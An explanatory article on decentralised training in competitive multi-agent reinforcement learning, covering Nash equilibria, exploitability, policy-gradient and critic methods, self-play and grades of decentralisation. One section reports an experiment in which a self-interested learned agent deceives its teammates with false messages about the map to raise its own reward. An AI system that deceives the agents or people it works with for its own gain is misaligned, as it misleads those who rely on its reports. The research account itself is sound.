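# Decentralised training and execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the case for it when agents compete

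## Games, policies and critics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each agent's reward also depends on what the others do. The agents may be teammates, like robots in a warehouse, or opponents, like card players. In decentralised training with decentralised execution (DTDE), each agent learns and acts using only its own observations, actions and rewards. This seems natural for opponents, who have little reason to share their data. Whether it works well for them is harder to judge, and requires some game theory, which defines good play against opponents who are also choosing their actions, and some knowledge of how an agent improves its play from experience.

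### One-shot games and equilibrium

In the simplest game, all players choose an action at the same time, and the combination of actions determines each player's reward. A player's policy is its rule for choosing, and in general it gives a probability to each action, since a player may do best by being unpredictable. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that game theorists usually assume the players know the rules and payoffs and ask which strategies are good, while researchers in multi-agent learning usually assume the agents know neither and must learn by playing.

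Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a team game, which Murphy calls a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, and the difficulty is in coordinating and working out whose action earned it. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the rewards. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both inform. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves five years.

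A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most reward, given what everyone else does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which every player is already playing a best response, so no one gains by changing its own policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to inform, though both would be better off if they both stayed silent. Other games have several equilibria with different rewards, and computer scientists expect no efficient method for finding even one in general.

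Two-player zero-sum games are far better behaved. Write U(μ, ν) for the first player's expected reward when the first player uses policy μ and the second uses ν. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max over μ of min over ν of U(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of U(μ, ν).

In a two-player zero-sum game, the first player can secure the same expected return whether it commits to a policy before a perfectly informed opponent responds or the opponent commits first. This return is the minimax value of the game. A player who adopts a minimax policy secures at least that value against any opponent, and the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax policies. All equilibria therefore give a player the same expected return, and a player can prepare an equilibrium policy without knowing whom it will face.

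### Matching pennies

In a simple example game, two players each show heads or tails on a coin at the same time. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the opposite.

Let p be the matcher's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and let q be the same quantity for the mismatcher. Both run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), with 0 for a fair coin. The matcher shows heads with probability (1 + p)/2 and the mismatcher with probability (1 + q)/2, so the coins agree with probability

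(1 + p)(1 + q)/4 + (1 − p)(1 − q)/4 = (1 + pq)/2.

The matcher's expected payoff is the chance of agreement minus the chance of disagreement, which comes to pq. The mismatcher's is −pq.

The matcher's best response is to always show heads if q is positive and always tails if q is negative, which earns it |q|. The mismatcher does the reverse in response to p, which holds the matcher to −|p|. The matcher can guarantee itself at least 0 only by setting p = 0, and the mismatcher can hold the matcher to 0 or less only by setting q = 0. The only equilibrium is therefore p = q = 0, and the minimax value is 0.

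### Exploitability

Learning agents seldom land exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need to measure how far off they are. Exploitability does this by asking how much a perfect opponent could take:

exploitability(μ, ν) = ½ [max over μ′ of U(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of U(μ, ν′)].

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, interpret the exploitability formula as the expected winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each side half the time. Exploitability is also the average of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the formula's first term is |q| and its second is −|p|, so exploitability is (|p| + |q|)/2.

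Suppose the matcher shows heads 60% of the time, so p = 0.2, and the mismatcher flips a fair coin. The matcher's average payoff is 0.2 × 0 = 0, the same as at equilibrium. But an opponent who noticed the bias could win 0.2 a round by always showing tails. The matcher can't gain by exploiting the fair coin, so exploitability, the average of the two possible gains, is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. A matcher who always shows heads also breaks even against the fair coin, but exploitability is then 0.5. Every policy breaks even against a fair coin, so results against one opponent are a poor guide to how safe a policy is.

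| Matcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows heads | p | q | Matcher's payoff | Exploitability | Sum without the half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column matters because papers follow two conventions. Rudolph and colleagues and Murphy halve the total. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of learning in zero-sum games, leaves out the half and uses the term exploitability gap. Murphy calls the sum of every player's possible gain NashConv, and many theory papers use the term duality gap. In a two-player zero-sum game, all three are the same number, twice the exploitability. The factor of two doesn't affect how fast an algorithm converges, but it matters when comparing figures from different papers.

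*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) argues against measuring the distance between the learned probabilities and the equilibrium ones, because such distances have no strategic meaning. Two policies can differ a great deal in ways that no opponent can exploit, for instance by splitting their play differently between two actions with identical payoffs.

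Low exploitability protects a policy against the worst-case opponent but doesn't guarantee that it will profit from a weak one. In matching pennies, for example, a player who chooses by flipping a fair coin only breaks even on average, even against someone who always shows heads. Rudolph and colleagues observe, however, that in complex games low exploitability tends to go with reliable wins. Exploitability is also hard to compute because it requires a best response, and finding one in a large game is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Researchers sometimes train an agent to approximate the best response. Since that agent may miss the best available line of play, the resulting estimate can be lower than the true exploitability but, apart from sampling error, not higher.

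### Games that unfold over time

Most games of interest last longer than one move. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, has these parts:

- a set of states, each a full description of the situation;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, giving the probability of each next state from the current state and all the players' actions together;
- a reward function for each player, which may depend on everybody's actions;
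- a starting distribution over states;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times as much as one now.

A player tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Some papers replace the discount with a chance of stopping. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021), the game ends at each step with at least a fixed positive probability, and the players add up their rewards without discounting until it does. If the game always continues with probability γ, the expected undiscounted sum equals the expected discounted one.

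When players see the whole state, a policy can be a rule from states to action probabilities. Matching pennies is a special case with one state and one move. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits the framework to Lloyd Shapley, who proved that two-player zero-sum Markov games have an equilibrium in such policies, and credits Fink with the extension to many players and general-sum rewards. Shapley's result also means that a zero-sum Markov game has a single minimax value, like a one-shot zero-sum game. The formula for exploitability is the same, with U as the expected total reward.

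Often the players see only part of the state. The model then adds an observation for each player at each step, and a policy must choose actions using only the player's own history of observations and actions. For example, in Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck, each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and then there is a single round of betting. A player holding the queen knows that the opponent has either the jack or the king but can't tell which, so the player must use the same betting probabilities in both cases. The minimax value still exists with this kind of hidden information, at least in finite games. Murphy notes that one can treat every complete deterministic policy as one action in a very large one-shot game, and von Neumann's theorem covers that game.

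A Markov game looks different to a player who cannot see what the others are doing. From that seat, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after one's own action aᵢ is an average over the other players' possible actions a₋ᵢ, weighted by their policies:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), summing over a₋ᵢ.

While the other players' policies stay fixed, a player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Once the others start to learn, the player's environment changes, which can make independent learners' policies cycle.

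### Learning by policy gradient

Policy gradient methods improve a policy directly. The agent plays for a while, recording its observations, actions and rewards. It then scores each action by the rewards that followed it, and adjusts its policy so that actions that did better than expected become more probable and the others less probable. It then plays again with the new policy.

The oldest version, REINFORCE, writes the policy π as a function of adjustable numbers θ, which in modern systems are the weights of a neural network. After an episode of play the update is

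θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here Gₜ is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onward, and η is a small step size. Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes the chosen action more likely. The baseline b(sₜ) is the reward the agent expected from that state; plain REINFORCE sets it to zero. In the independent version that Daskalakis and colleagues analyse, each player applies this type of update to its own recorded states, actions and rewards, without seeing the other player's actions.

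In matching pennies the matcher can adjust p directly. The gradient term is 1/(1 + p) for heads and −1/(1 − p) for tails. With p = 0 and an opponent at q = 0.2, p rises by η if the matcher shows heads and wins, and falls by η if it shows heads and loses. The signs reverse if it shows tails. Either way, p rises when the opponent shows heads, which happens 60% of the time, and falls otherwise, so its average rise is 0.2η per round. In general, p drifts by ηq per round, where q is the slope of the payoff pq with respect to p. The mismatcher, running the same rule on its payoff −pq, drifts by −ηp. Each player moves in the right direction on average using only its own coin and winnings, but the updates have high variance. In this example, a single round moves p by five times the average drift, and in the wrong direction 40% of the time.

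### Critics, advantages and PPO

The baseline is meant to reduce that noise. Subtracting it does not change the average update, as long as it does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and multiplying that sum by the baseline still gives zero. Any reasonable estimate of the expected reward can serve as the baseline, and the usual choice is the critic, a learned estimate of future reward.

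A critic can estimate the value V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy, or Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a there. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action's advantage over the policy's average return from that state. For example, if a matcher with p = 0.5, who shows heads three times in four, plays an opponent with q = 0.2, the matcher's expected return is 0.1. Heads is worth 0.2 and tails −0.2, so their advantages are 0.1 and −0.3. The advantage of heads is small because the matcher already plays it most of the time. Weighted by how often the matcher plays each action, the advantages average to zero.

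Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic. In long games, the critic also lets the agent learn before the game ends. The agent can estimate an advantage as r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward it just received plus the critic's discounted value estimate for the next state, minus the critic's estimate for the current state. This advantage estimate is much less noisy than a full return, but it inherits the critic's errors.

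An agent needs its critic only during training, because the policy chooses the actions. The critic can therefore use information that the policy will never have. A local critic uses only the information available to its own agent, while a central critic also uses the other agents' observations and actions. This choice is a large part of the difference between decentralised and centralised training.

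*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which reuses each batch of play for several updates. PPO scores an action by multiplying its advantage by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It also calculates the score with that ratio clipped to a narrow band around 1, and uses the lower of the two scores. This removes the incentive to move the policy far based on one batch.

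### Self-play

An agent learning a competitive game needs an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which the agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. Murphy describes a simple method for symmetric games such as chess, in which a single policy plays both sides and the board is swapped round when it plays the second. The copy playing the other side counts as part of the environment, so any single-agent method, including PPO, will run without modification.

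Murphy reports that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, and the program AlphaZero used it to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go. The guarantee fails when games have hidden information or simultaneous moves. Rudolph and colleagues warn that naively using a single-agent method in self-play can produce maximally exploitable policies. Some methods cannot avoid this because they can only represent policies that pick one action with certainty. In matching pennies, such a policy has p equal to 1 or −1, and the best opponent wins every round.

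Self-play specifies the opponent but not what information each learner may use. Daskalakis and colleagues class it as a centralised method because one controller optimises all the players' policies together. But a developer who controls both players can still train each on its own observations and rewards, or pool the data from both. Two rival firms training against each other can pool data only if they agree to share it.

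## What counts as decentralised training

The terms centralised and decentralised describe how much data learners may share, and most cases can be classified by what information each agent's update may use. A policy uses information to choose an action, and the learning algorithm uses information to change the policy. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) therefore lists the information available to the agent separately from the information available to its learning algorithm. Amato writes about teammates who share a reward, but the same lists apply to opponents if each player has its own reward.

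In centralised training with centralised execution (CTCE), one controller reads every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action. Each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions, so ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, treats CTCE as an upper bound on what a group could achieve. CTCE rarely arises between opponents, since a single controller would have no opponent.

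In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), each agent acts on its own history, but the algorithm that updates it may use the observations, actions and rewards of all the agents, and often the true state of the simulator too. In decentralised training and execution (DTDE), the algorithm can use only the information available to its own agent, plus that agent's reward.

In matching pennies, the matcher's update under DTDE uses only its own coin and its winnings, which makes its steps noisy. Under CTDE, the update could also use q, the mismatcher's bias towards heads, so the matcher's own bias p could change by ηq every round, without noise. In both cases, the matcher has to play without seeing q.

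The boundary between CTDE and DTDE is not fully settled. Amato observes that CTDE "has never been formally defined" and interprets it broadly to include any information or coordination that agents have during training but not during execution. Descriptions of DTDE also vary. *MARLEM* describes DTDE as having no central training coordinator, while *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes it as having no shared training infrastructure.

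### Where the terms come from

The decentralised approach goes back to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), which tested whether agents that cooperate outperform agents that learn alone. In the experiments, hunters chased prey around a grid. Each hunter used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and corrects an estimate after every move. Some hunters learned independently, keeping their own estimates and exchanging nothing. Others told each other what they saw, passed on records of successful hunts or shared their learned policies.

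Sharing policies or records made the hunters learn faster but left their final performance the same. Sharing sightings slowed training when the hunters could see only a short way, but helped when they could see further. When it took two hunters to catch the prey, partners who could sense each other eventually did better than independent hunters. Tan's experiment, which introduced independent learning to the field as a baseline for teammates, had no adapting opponents because the prey moved at random.

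*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes learners that ignore the other agents from joint-action learners, which estimate the value of each combination of everyone's actions and so must see what the others did. The agents it studies also cooperate.

Centralised training has a separate origin in planning. Amato traces it to research on team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, in which a planner solved the problem for the whole team and then gave each member its part. In 2002, Bernstein and colleagues applied the idea to planning for agents that each see only part of their environment. Reinforcement learning researchers, including Kraemer and Banerjee (2016), later turned the planning stage into a training stage.

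Economists studying how players might learn to reach an equilibrium developed their own terms. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions, though they may depend on the other players' strategies. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, call a rule radically uncoupled if it depends on neither the opponent's payoffs nor the opponent's actions, so a player using it need not know that an opponent exists.

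### Grades of decentralisation

The economists' terms make finer distinctions than CTDE and DTDE, and later theorists have tightened the definitions. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, keep the term "radically uncoupled" but also forbid players to share random numbers, communicate or see one another's policies. Daskalakis and colleagues define "strong independence", under which players cannot even agree beforehand to take different roles.

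| Grade | What a player's update may use | What the grade rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Everyone's observations, actions, rewards and policies, and the full state | Nothing during training |
| Visible actions | The player's own data and the actions the others took | The others' private observations and policies |
| Uncoupled | The player's own payoff function and the others' strategies | The others' payoff functions |
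| Radically uncoupled, 2006 sense | The player's own actions and the payoffs they brought | The others' actions and payoffs |
| Radically uncoupled, 2026 sense | The player's own feedback | Also the others' policies, value estimates and random numbers, all communication and all shared randomness |
| Strong independence | The player's own recorded games, in private storage | Also any agreement on different roles, such as different step sizes |

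The rows are ordered only roughly from loose to strict, because an uncoupled learner may know the opponent's full strategy, which is more than a learner gets from watching the opponent's moves. Hart and Mas-Colell restrict knowledge of other players' payoffs because it is much easier to observe what other players do than why they do it. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's, which are the same numbers with the sign changed, so the restriction has no effect. Fiegel and colleagues, who study zero-sum games, therefore use "uncoupled" in a stronger sense that also hides the opponent's actions.

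A player can sometimes deduce its opponent's action without observing it. In matching pennies, a matcher who shows heads and loses knows that the other coin showed tails. It can't deduce this if payoffs are random, for example if a match wins only two times in three. The radically uncoupled grades restrict what a player observes, but how much it can deduce from its payoffs depends on the game.

In Foster and Young's regret testing, a player learns from its own payoffs alone. It follows a fixed policy for a long stretch but occasionally picks an action at random. At the end of the stretch, it compares its average payoff from ordinary play with the average payoff each action earned when picked at random. If some action did clearly better, the player switches to a new policy, chosen partly at random. Otherwise it keeps its current policy. In any finite two-player game, with suitable settings,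 players who follow this rule are eventually close to an equilibrium most of the time.

The 2026 definition does not specify how much feedback each player gets. Yorulmaz and colleagues study a version in which each player sees only its own states, actions and costs, and a full-feedback version in which each player also learns the exact expected cost of every action in every state, given the others' current policies. Outside a simulator, players can't get this extra information by playing the game, so only the limited-feedback version matches DTDE as rivals would experience it.

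Strong independence rules out agreements between players before training. In the method that Daskalakis and colleagues analyse, each player learns only from its own recorded games, but their proof requires one player to take much smaller learning steps than the other. The players must agree beforehand which of them will do so, so the method is not strongly independent.

Even strong independence does not remove some common assumptions. Amato notes that the usual decentralised methods assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on data from the same play. Rival firms have no reason to assure each other of this. Without these assumptions, the methods lose their convergence guarantees, though they may still work in practice.

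None of these definitions fully rules out communication, because players can pass messages through how they play. Suppose two players face an unknown zero-sum game with two actions each and fixed payoffs. They agree that the first will play A, A, B, B and the second C, D, C, D. After four rounds, each player knows the payoff of every combination without having seen any of the other's moves, and can work out the equilibrium alone. Daskalakis and colleagues try to exclude such schemes by letting each player store only a constant number of past games and parameter vectors, but they acknowledge that a precise rule is hard to write. Fiegel and colleagues face the same difficulty, because a player can pass bits to the other through an artificial choice of policy.

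### Hard cases

In many training set-ups for competitive games, the degree of decentralisation is not obvious. A common example is self-play in which a single network plays both seats with a local critic. In poker, such a critic sees only the cards of the player whose action it is evaluating, so its estimates for one player do not use the other's hand. But the training is pooled, because each game updates the shared network with both seats' observations, actions and rewards, and what the network learns in one seat changes how it plays in the other.

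Amato also classes methods in which teammates share a network as CTDE, because agents that learn separately could not share one. This includes the standard implementations of independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent nominally runs PPO on its own, though Amato adds that versions without sharing can also perform well. Tan had earlier made the same distinction, counting hunters who used one policy as cooperating. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts algorithms by the information available in training and in execution, and marks a shared network with a separate suffix on the algorithm's name.

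If the developer instead gives each seat its own network, critic, data and random numbers, the two learners are radically uncoupled in the 2026 sense, even if one computer runs both. So the label "self-play" doesn't determine how decentralised the training is. Daskalakis and colleagues class self-play as centralised, yet they accept that Nash V-learning, which comes from a 2020 paper with "self-play" in its title, meets their requirement for independent learning.

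When a learner trains against an opponent with a frozen policy, the opponent is part of the environment. The learner needs only its own observations, actions and rewards, which satisfies both radically uncoupled definitions. If the opponent is a finished product, such as a commercial chess program, the training requires no agreement between the players. But if two learners take turns, so that one stays fixed while the other trains, they need some signal about whose turn it is. Amato excludes turn-taking from decentralised training for this reason. It also fails strong independence, because the players hold different roles at any moment.

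A league trains the learner against a store of frozen opponents instead of just one. The store usually holds past versions of the learner, sometimes along with agents trained to beat it, and a scheduler picks the next match. Each update can still be radically uncoupled, but the scheduler has access to every policy in the store and may choose matches by comparing results across all of them. That makes it a central training coordinator, which *MARLEM*'s definition of DTDE excludes. If new members start as copies of old ones, they also inherit what those learned, so training is pooled. A firm can run a league of its own agents without a rival's help, but two firms could fill a joint league only by handing over their agents.

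Learners that share a random seed can coordinate without exchanging data. Many agents learn from random samples of a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When teammates sample different moments, they learn from mismatched experience, which makes training unstable. One remedy is to give them buffers of equal size and the same seed, so that each samples the same moments from its own buffer. Amato puts this in a grey area between DTDE and CTDE. An algorithm from Fiegel and colleagues also starts from a random number shared by both players, so that they experiment in the same rounds and play their best current policies in the rest.

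Such learners do not observe each other's actions or payoffs, so they are radically uncoupled in the 2006 sense but not in the 2026 one. Yorulmaz and colleagues set aside two earlier families of algorithms partly for this reason. In V-learning, players train separately but must draw a common index from the learning history at execution, and in SPoCMAR they need common random bits during training as well. The stricter definition makes sense for rivals, because a player who shares a seed with its opponent knows in which rounds the opponent is only experimenting and could exploit that.

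Chess moves are public, so each player observes everything the opponent does. A chess learner therefore meets the visible-actions grade and cannot meet the radically uncoupled ones, but it still counts as DTDE because it uses only its own observations. Pooling the players' information would add very little, since a central critic would see the same board as a local one and each player knows the other's payoff in a zero-sum game. Only the opponent's policy and estimates remain private. A player can even record its games and train on the moves of both sides, which hidden cards would prevent in poker.

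In team games, training can be centralised within each team and decentralised between teams. This happens when each team trains its players with a critic that sees all its own members, and the teams share nothing with each other. The two-player definitions apply if each team is treated as one player. Training between the teams is then as decentralised as the game allows: radically uncoupled if neither team sees the other's actions, and at the visible-actions grade if they do. Describing such a system as CTDE may be accurate only for training within a team, so a reader has to check whose observations the critic receives. In MADDPG, a well-known CTDE method, each critic also sees the opponents' observations and actions, so data is pooled across teams.

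Researchers often describe methods as fully decentralised when agents have no central server and pass messages to their neighbours during training. These methods are not fully decentralised by the information test, because each update uses something that another agent sent. They also fail the 2026 definition, and they may not even be uncoupled if the messages contain rewards. Amato prefers to call them distributed or networked. Others use DTDE more loosely, and *Training Cross-Morphology Embodied AI Agents* (2025) includes peer-to-peer communication in its account of the term. Message-passing suits allies who lack a central computer, but opponents could use it only if they agreed to share information with each other.

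### Local critics and separate parties

People use "decentralised training" to describe an algorithm in which each agent has a local critic and learns from its own data. They also use it to describe a situation in which separate parties run the learners and cannot see each other's data. Either can occur without the other. Huh and Mohapatra (2023) make a similar distinction in their survey, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They call decentralisation natural when physical limits such as communication range impose it, and artificial when designers adopt it to make a problem easier to handle.

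Naming whole algorithms adds to the confusion. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) argue that papers tend to present complete algorithms without making clear which aspect of the system each one changes. They propose describing eight parts of a system separately, including the training mode, the communication between agents and how agents model one another. Under that scheme, the term "local critic" describes one part of a system but does not specify who owns the critic.

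Local critics and separate control of the players can each occur without the other. A developer who controls both players can give each a local critic, then switch to central critics to compare the results. Separate parties don't have to use local critics either. A firm that expects to face a rival can build a simulator, train a stand-in for the rival, and use a central critic that uses information from both simulated sides, even though the firm has no access to the real rival's data.

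DTDE becomes unavoidable in a narrower case, when there is no centralised training phase and the agents must learn while they interact. Amato states this condition for teammates. For opponents, it means learning from live play against the actual rival, as when two trading programs keep adjusting to each other in a real market. Each firm sees its own orders and profits and whatever the market makes public, but cannot ask for the rest.

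The distinction also affects which results apply to whom. If a developer trains both sides in one simulator and finds that local critics do as well as central ones, two firms training apart would not necessarily do equally well, because the developer's agents may also share a network, a schedule and step sizes. A proof that radically uncoupled learners reach an equilibrium applies more widely, since a developer can also choose to run such learners. Limits on these learners need not apply to a developer who runs both players. Fiegel and colleagues prove that uncoupled learners in zero-sum games cannot approach equilibrium faster than a certain rate if the policies they actually play must converge. They add that players who could see each other's moves would escape the limit, and a developer can let its players do so.

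## The case for training rivals apart

The argument for training opponents apart is partly about what rivals are able to share, and partly about whether sharing would help them. It makes five claims:

1. A rival's observations, rewards and parameters are not available, and the rival has no reason to disclose them.
2. A player could not trust the information if a rival did provide it.
3. A critic fitted to the rivals it met in training will misjudge new ones.
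4. Teams want a central critic for coordination and for dividing the credit for a shared reward, and opponents need neither.
5. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can secure the game's value while knowing nothing about its rival.

The claims about disclosure and trust concern players with different owners. The other claims, if true, would also give a developer who controls both sides a reason to train them separately.

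### What rivals keep private

In a zero-sum game, each player knows its rival's reward. The rival's observations, policy and critic stay private, and a player who is still learning has good reason to keep its own private too. In matching pennies, for instance, a matcher who favours heads breaks even against a mismatcher who plays heads and tails equally, but loses on average once the mismatcher learns of the bias and plays tails. Only a player who has reached a minimax policy can reveal it without the rival being able to exploit it, and a learner spends most of its training before that point. Outside zero-sum games, rewards are private too. Two shops competing on price, for example, do not see each other's profits.

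Pooled training needs much of this private information. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, which trains each agent's critic on the observations and actions of all the agents, including opponents. To update the critic, the algorithm must also compute what a recent copy of every other agent's policy would do next. The paper includes a variant for agents that lack the others' policies, in which each agent fits its own model of how the others behave. But the model predicts another agent's action from that agent's observations, so a poker player could fit it only by seeing the opponent's cards.

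The case for training rivals apart is strongest when the players have different owners and the game hides something, as poker and most markets do. Researchers rarely face the problem of separate owners, because one developer runs every agent in a simulation. Lowe and colleagues rightly call access to the other agents' observations and policies "not a particularly restrictive assumption" for training in that setting. The case is also weaker when moves are public, as in chess.

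### Why a rival's messages are suspect

Suppose the mismatcher announces that it shows heads 60% of the time. If this is true, the matcher can always show heads and win 0.2 a round on average. If the mismatcher actually shows heads 40% of the time, a matcher that believes the announcement loses 0.2 a round. The mismatcher gains from being believed only when it lies, so the matcher should ignore the announcement. The same holds in any two-player zero-sum game, because any gain a message gives the receiver is an equal loss for the sender.

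Most real conflicts are less pure than this. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when one agent in a cooperating group starts to look after itself. Their agents move around a grid, see only their immediate surroundings, and exchange messages with any agent within range. The messages are strings of numbers that a neural network learns to write and read. There were three tasks:

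- In coverage, six agents explore a map, and an agent earns a reward for entering a cell that no agent has visited.
- In split coverage, only cells on the right-hand side of the map count.
- In path planning, sixteen agents head for separate goals without colliding, and each earns a reward for every step it spends at its goal.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a team of communicating agents to maximise the sum of their rewards. They then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained it to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. They ran one version in which this agent could send messages and one in which it could not. Finally, they let the rest of the team resume training. The table gives the average return per agent.

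| Task | Agents | Original team | Newcomer silent | Newcomer sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Newcomer | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage | Newcomer | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Path planning | Newcomer | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

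Being able to send messages raised the newcomer's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning, but lowered the team's. In path planning, the team's return fell to 8.9, compared with 22.4 for a team with no messages and no newcomer. To find out what the newcomer was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct a sender's observations from its messages. The network did this much better for the team's messages than for the newcomer's. The newcomer's messages gave the others a false picture of the map, though nobody had programmed it to deceive. When the map kept the agents apart, so that they no longer competed for the same cells, the newcomer's messages did not affect anyone's return.

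The best evidence against the distrust argument is in the last column of the table. Once the team resumed training, it recovered most of what it had lost, and the newcomer ended up earning less than it had when silent. A learner that keeps adapting can apparently learn to discount lies. But Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the two sides in turn and left joint training to future work, so their results do not show whether a newcomer that also kept adapting would find new lies.

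Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for rivals. First, the agents used the messages while acting, whereas a central critic uses a rival's data only in training. False data would presumably corrupt a critic's estimates too, but the experiment did not test this. Second, the newcomer's updates took account of how its messages changed every other agent's choices, which was possible because one program held all the policies. A rival firm would not normally have access to the other agents' policies, so it would find deception harder to learn. A firm that handed over its network for joint training would give its rival that access.

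### Critics and unfamiliar opponents

A critic learns to predict reward from games against particular opponents, so its predictions can go wrong when the opponent changes. Because the critic helps to shape the policy, the policy can suffer too. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents in competitive games can come to rely on the habits of the competitors they trained with and may fail when those competitors change strategy.

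It is less clear that central critics fit themselves more closely to the opponents they train against. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies trains against a mismatcher who shows heads 60% of the time. A local critic learns that heads is worth 0.2 and tails −0.2. Against a new mismatcher who shows heads 40% of the time, both estimates have the wrong sign. A central critic that sees both coins learns that every match is worth 1 and every mismatch −1, which is true against any opponent. So in a one-move game, only the local critic fits itself to the opponent. The difference is smaller in longer games, because the value of a move also depends on how the rival plays afterwards, and a central critic learns that from the rivals it trained against.

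Learners without a central critic do overfit to the players they train with. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired players from different runs. In their game of laser tag, two players with a limited view move around a map and score a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. On the smallest map, players who had trained together scored 30.4 points between them on average, while players from separate runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, where the players saw less of the game, the losses were 63% and 72%. There was almost no loss in games of collecting apples or walking to a destination, where the players hardly needed to respond to each other.

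This measure adds up both players' rewards, so it would detect nothing in a zero-sum game, where the sum is always zero. Laser tag is not zero-sum, because a player who is hit loses time but no points. The experiment therefore shows that independent learners adapt to a particular partner's habits, which is evidence against the idea that local critics prevent this. It does not show how badly they would lose to an unfamiliar opponent who was trying to beat them.

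Lanctot and colleagues reduced the losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15% by training each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones. Lowe and colleagues also vary the opponents, and combine this with a central critic. They give each agent several sub-policies and pick one at random for each game, so that opponents cannot adapt to a single style. A single owner can apply either method in its own simulator, but two rivals would have to give each other their policies.

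Local critics have an advantage after deployment. An agent that keeps learning against a new rival can still update a local critic, because the critic needs only information the agent itself has. A central critic also needs the rival's observations and cannot evaluate the new games without them.

### What teams get from a central critic

Researchers developed central critics largely with teams in mind. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents centralised training with decentralised execution as a leading principle of cooperative multi-agent learning. In *Survey of Recent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Utilizing Centralized Training*, Sharma, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) explain that it lets cooperating agents learn from fuller information about the state than any one of them has, which helps them coordinate. Some of the methods also help with credit assignment,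 the problem of working out whose actions earned a reward. If ten warehouse robots share a reward for each parcel delivered, an idle robot earns as much as a busy one, but a critic that sees all ten can estimate how much each contributed.

Opponents have no joint plan to agree on and no common reward to divide. In matching pennies, for example, each player receives its own payoff. If a central critic helped only with coordination and credit assignment, opponents could do without one.

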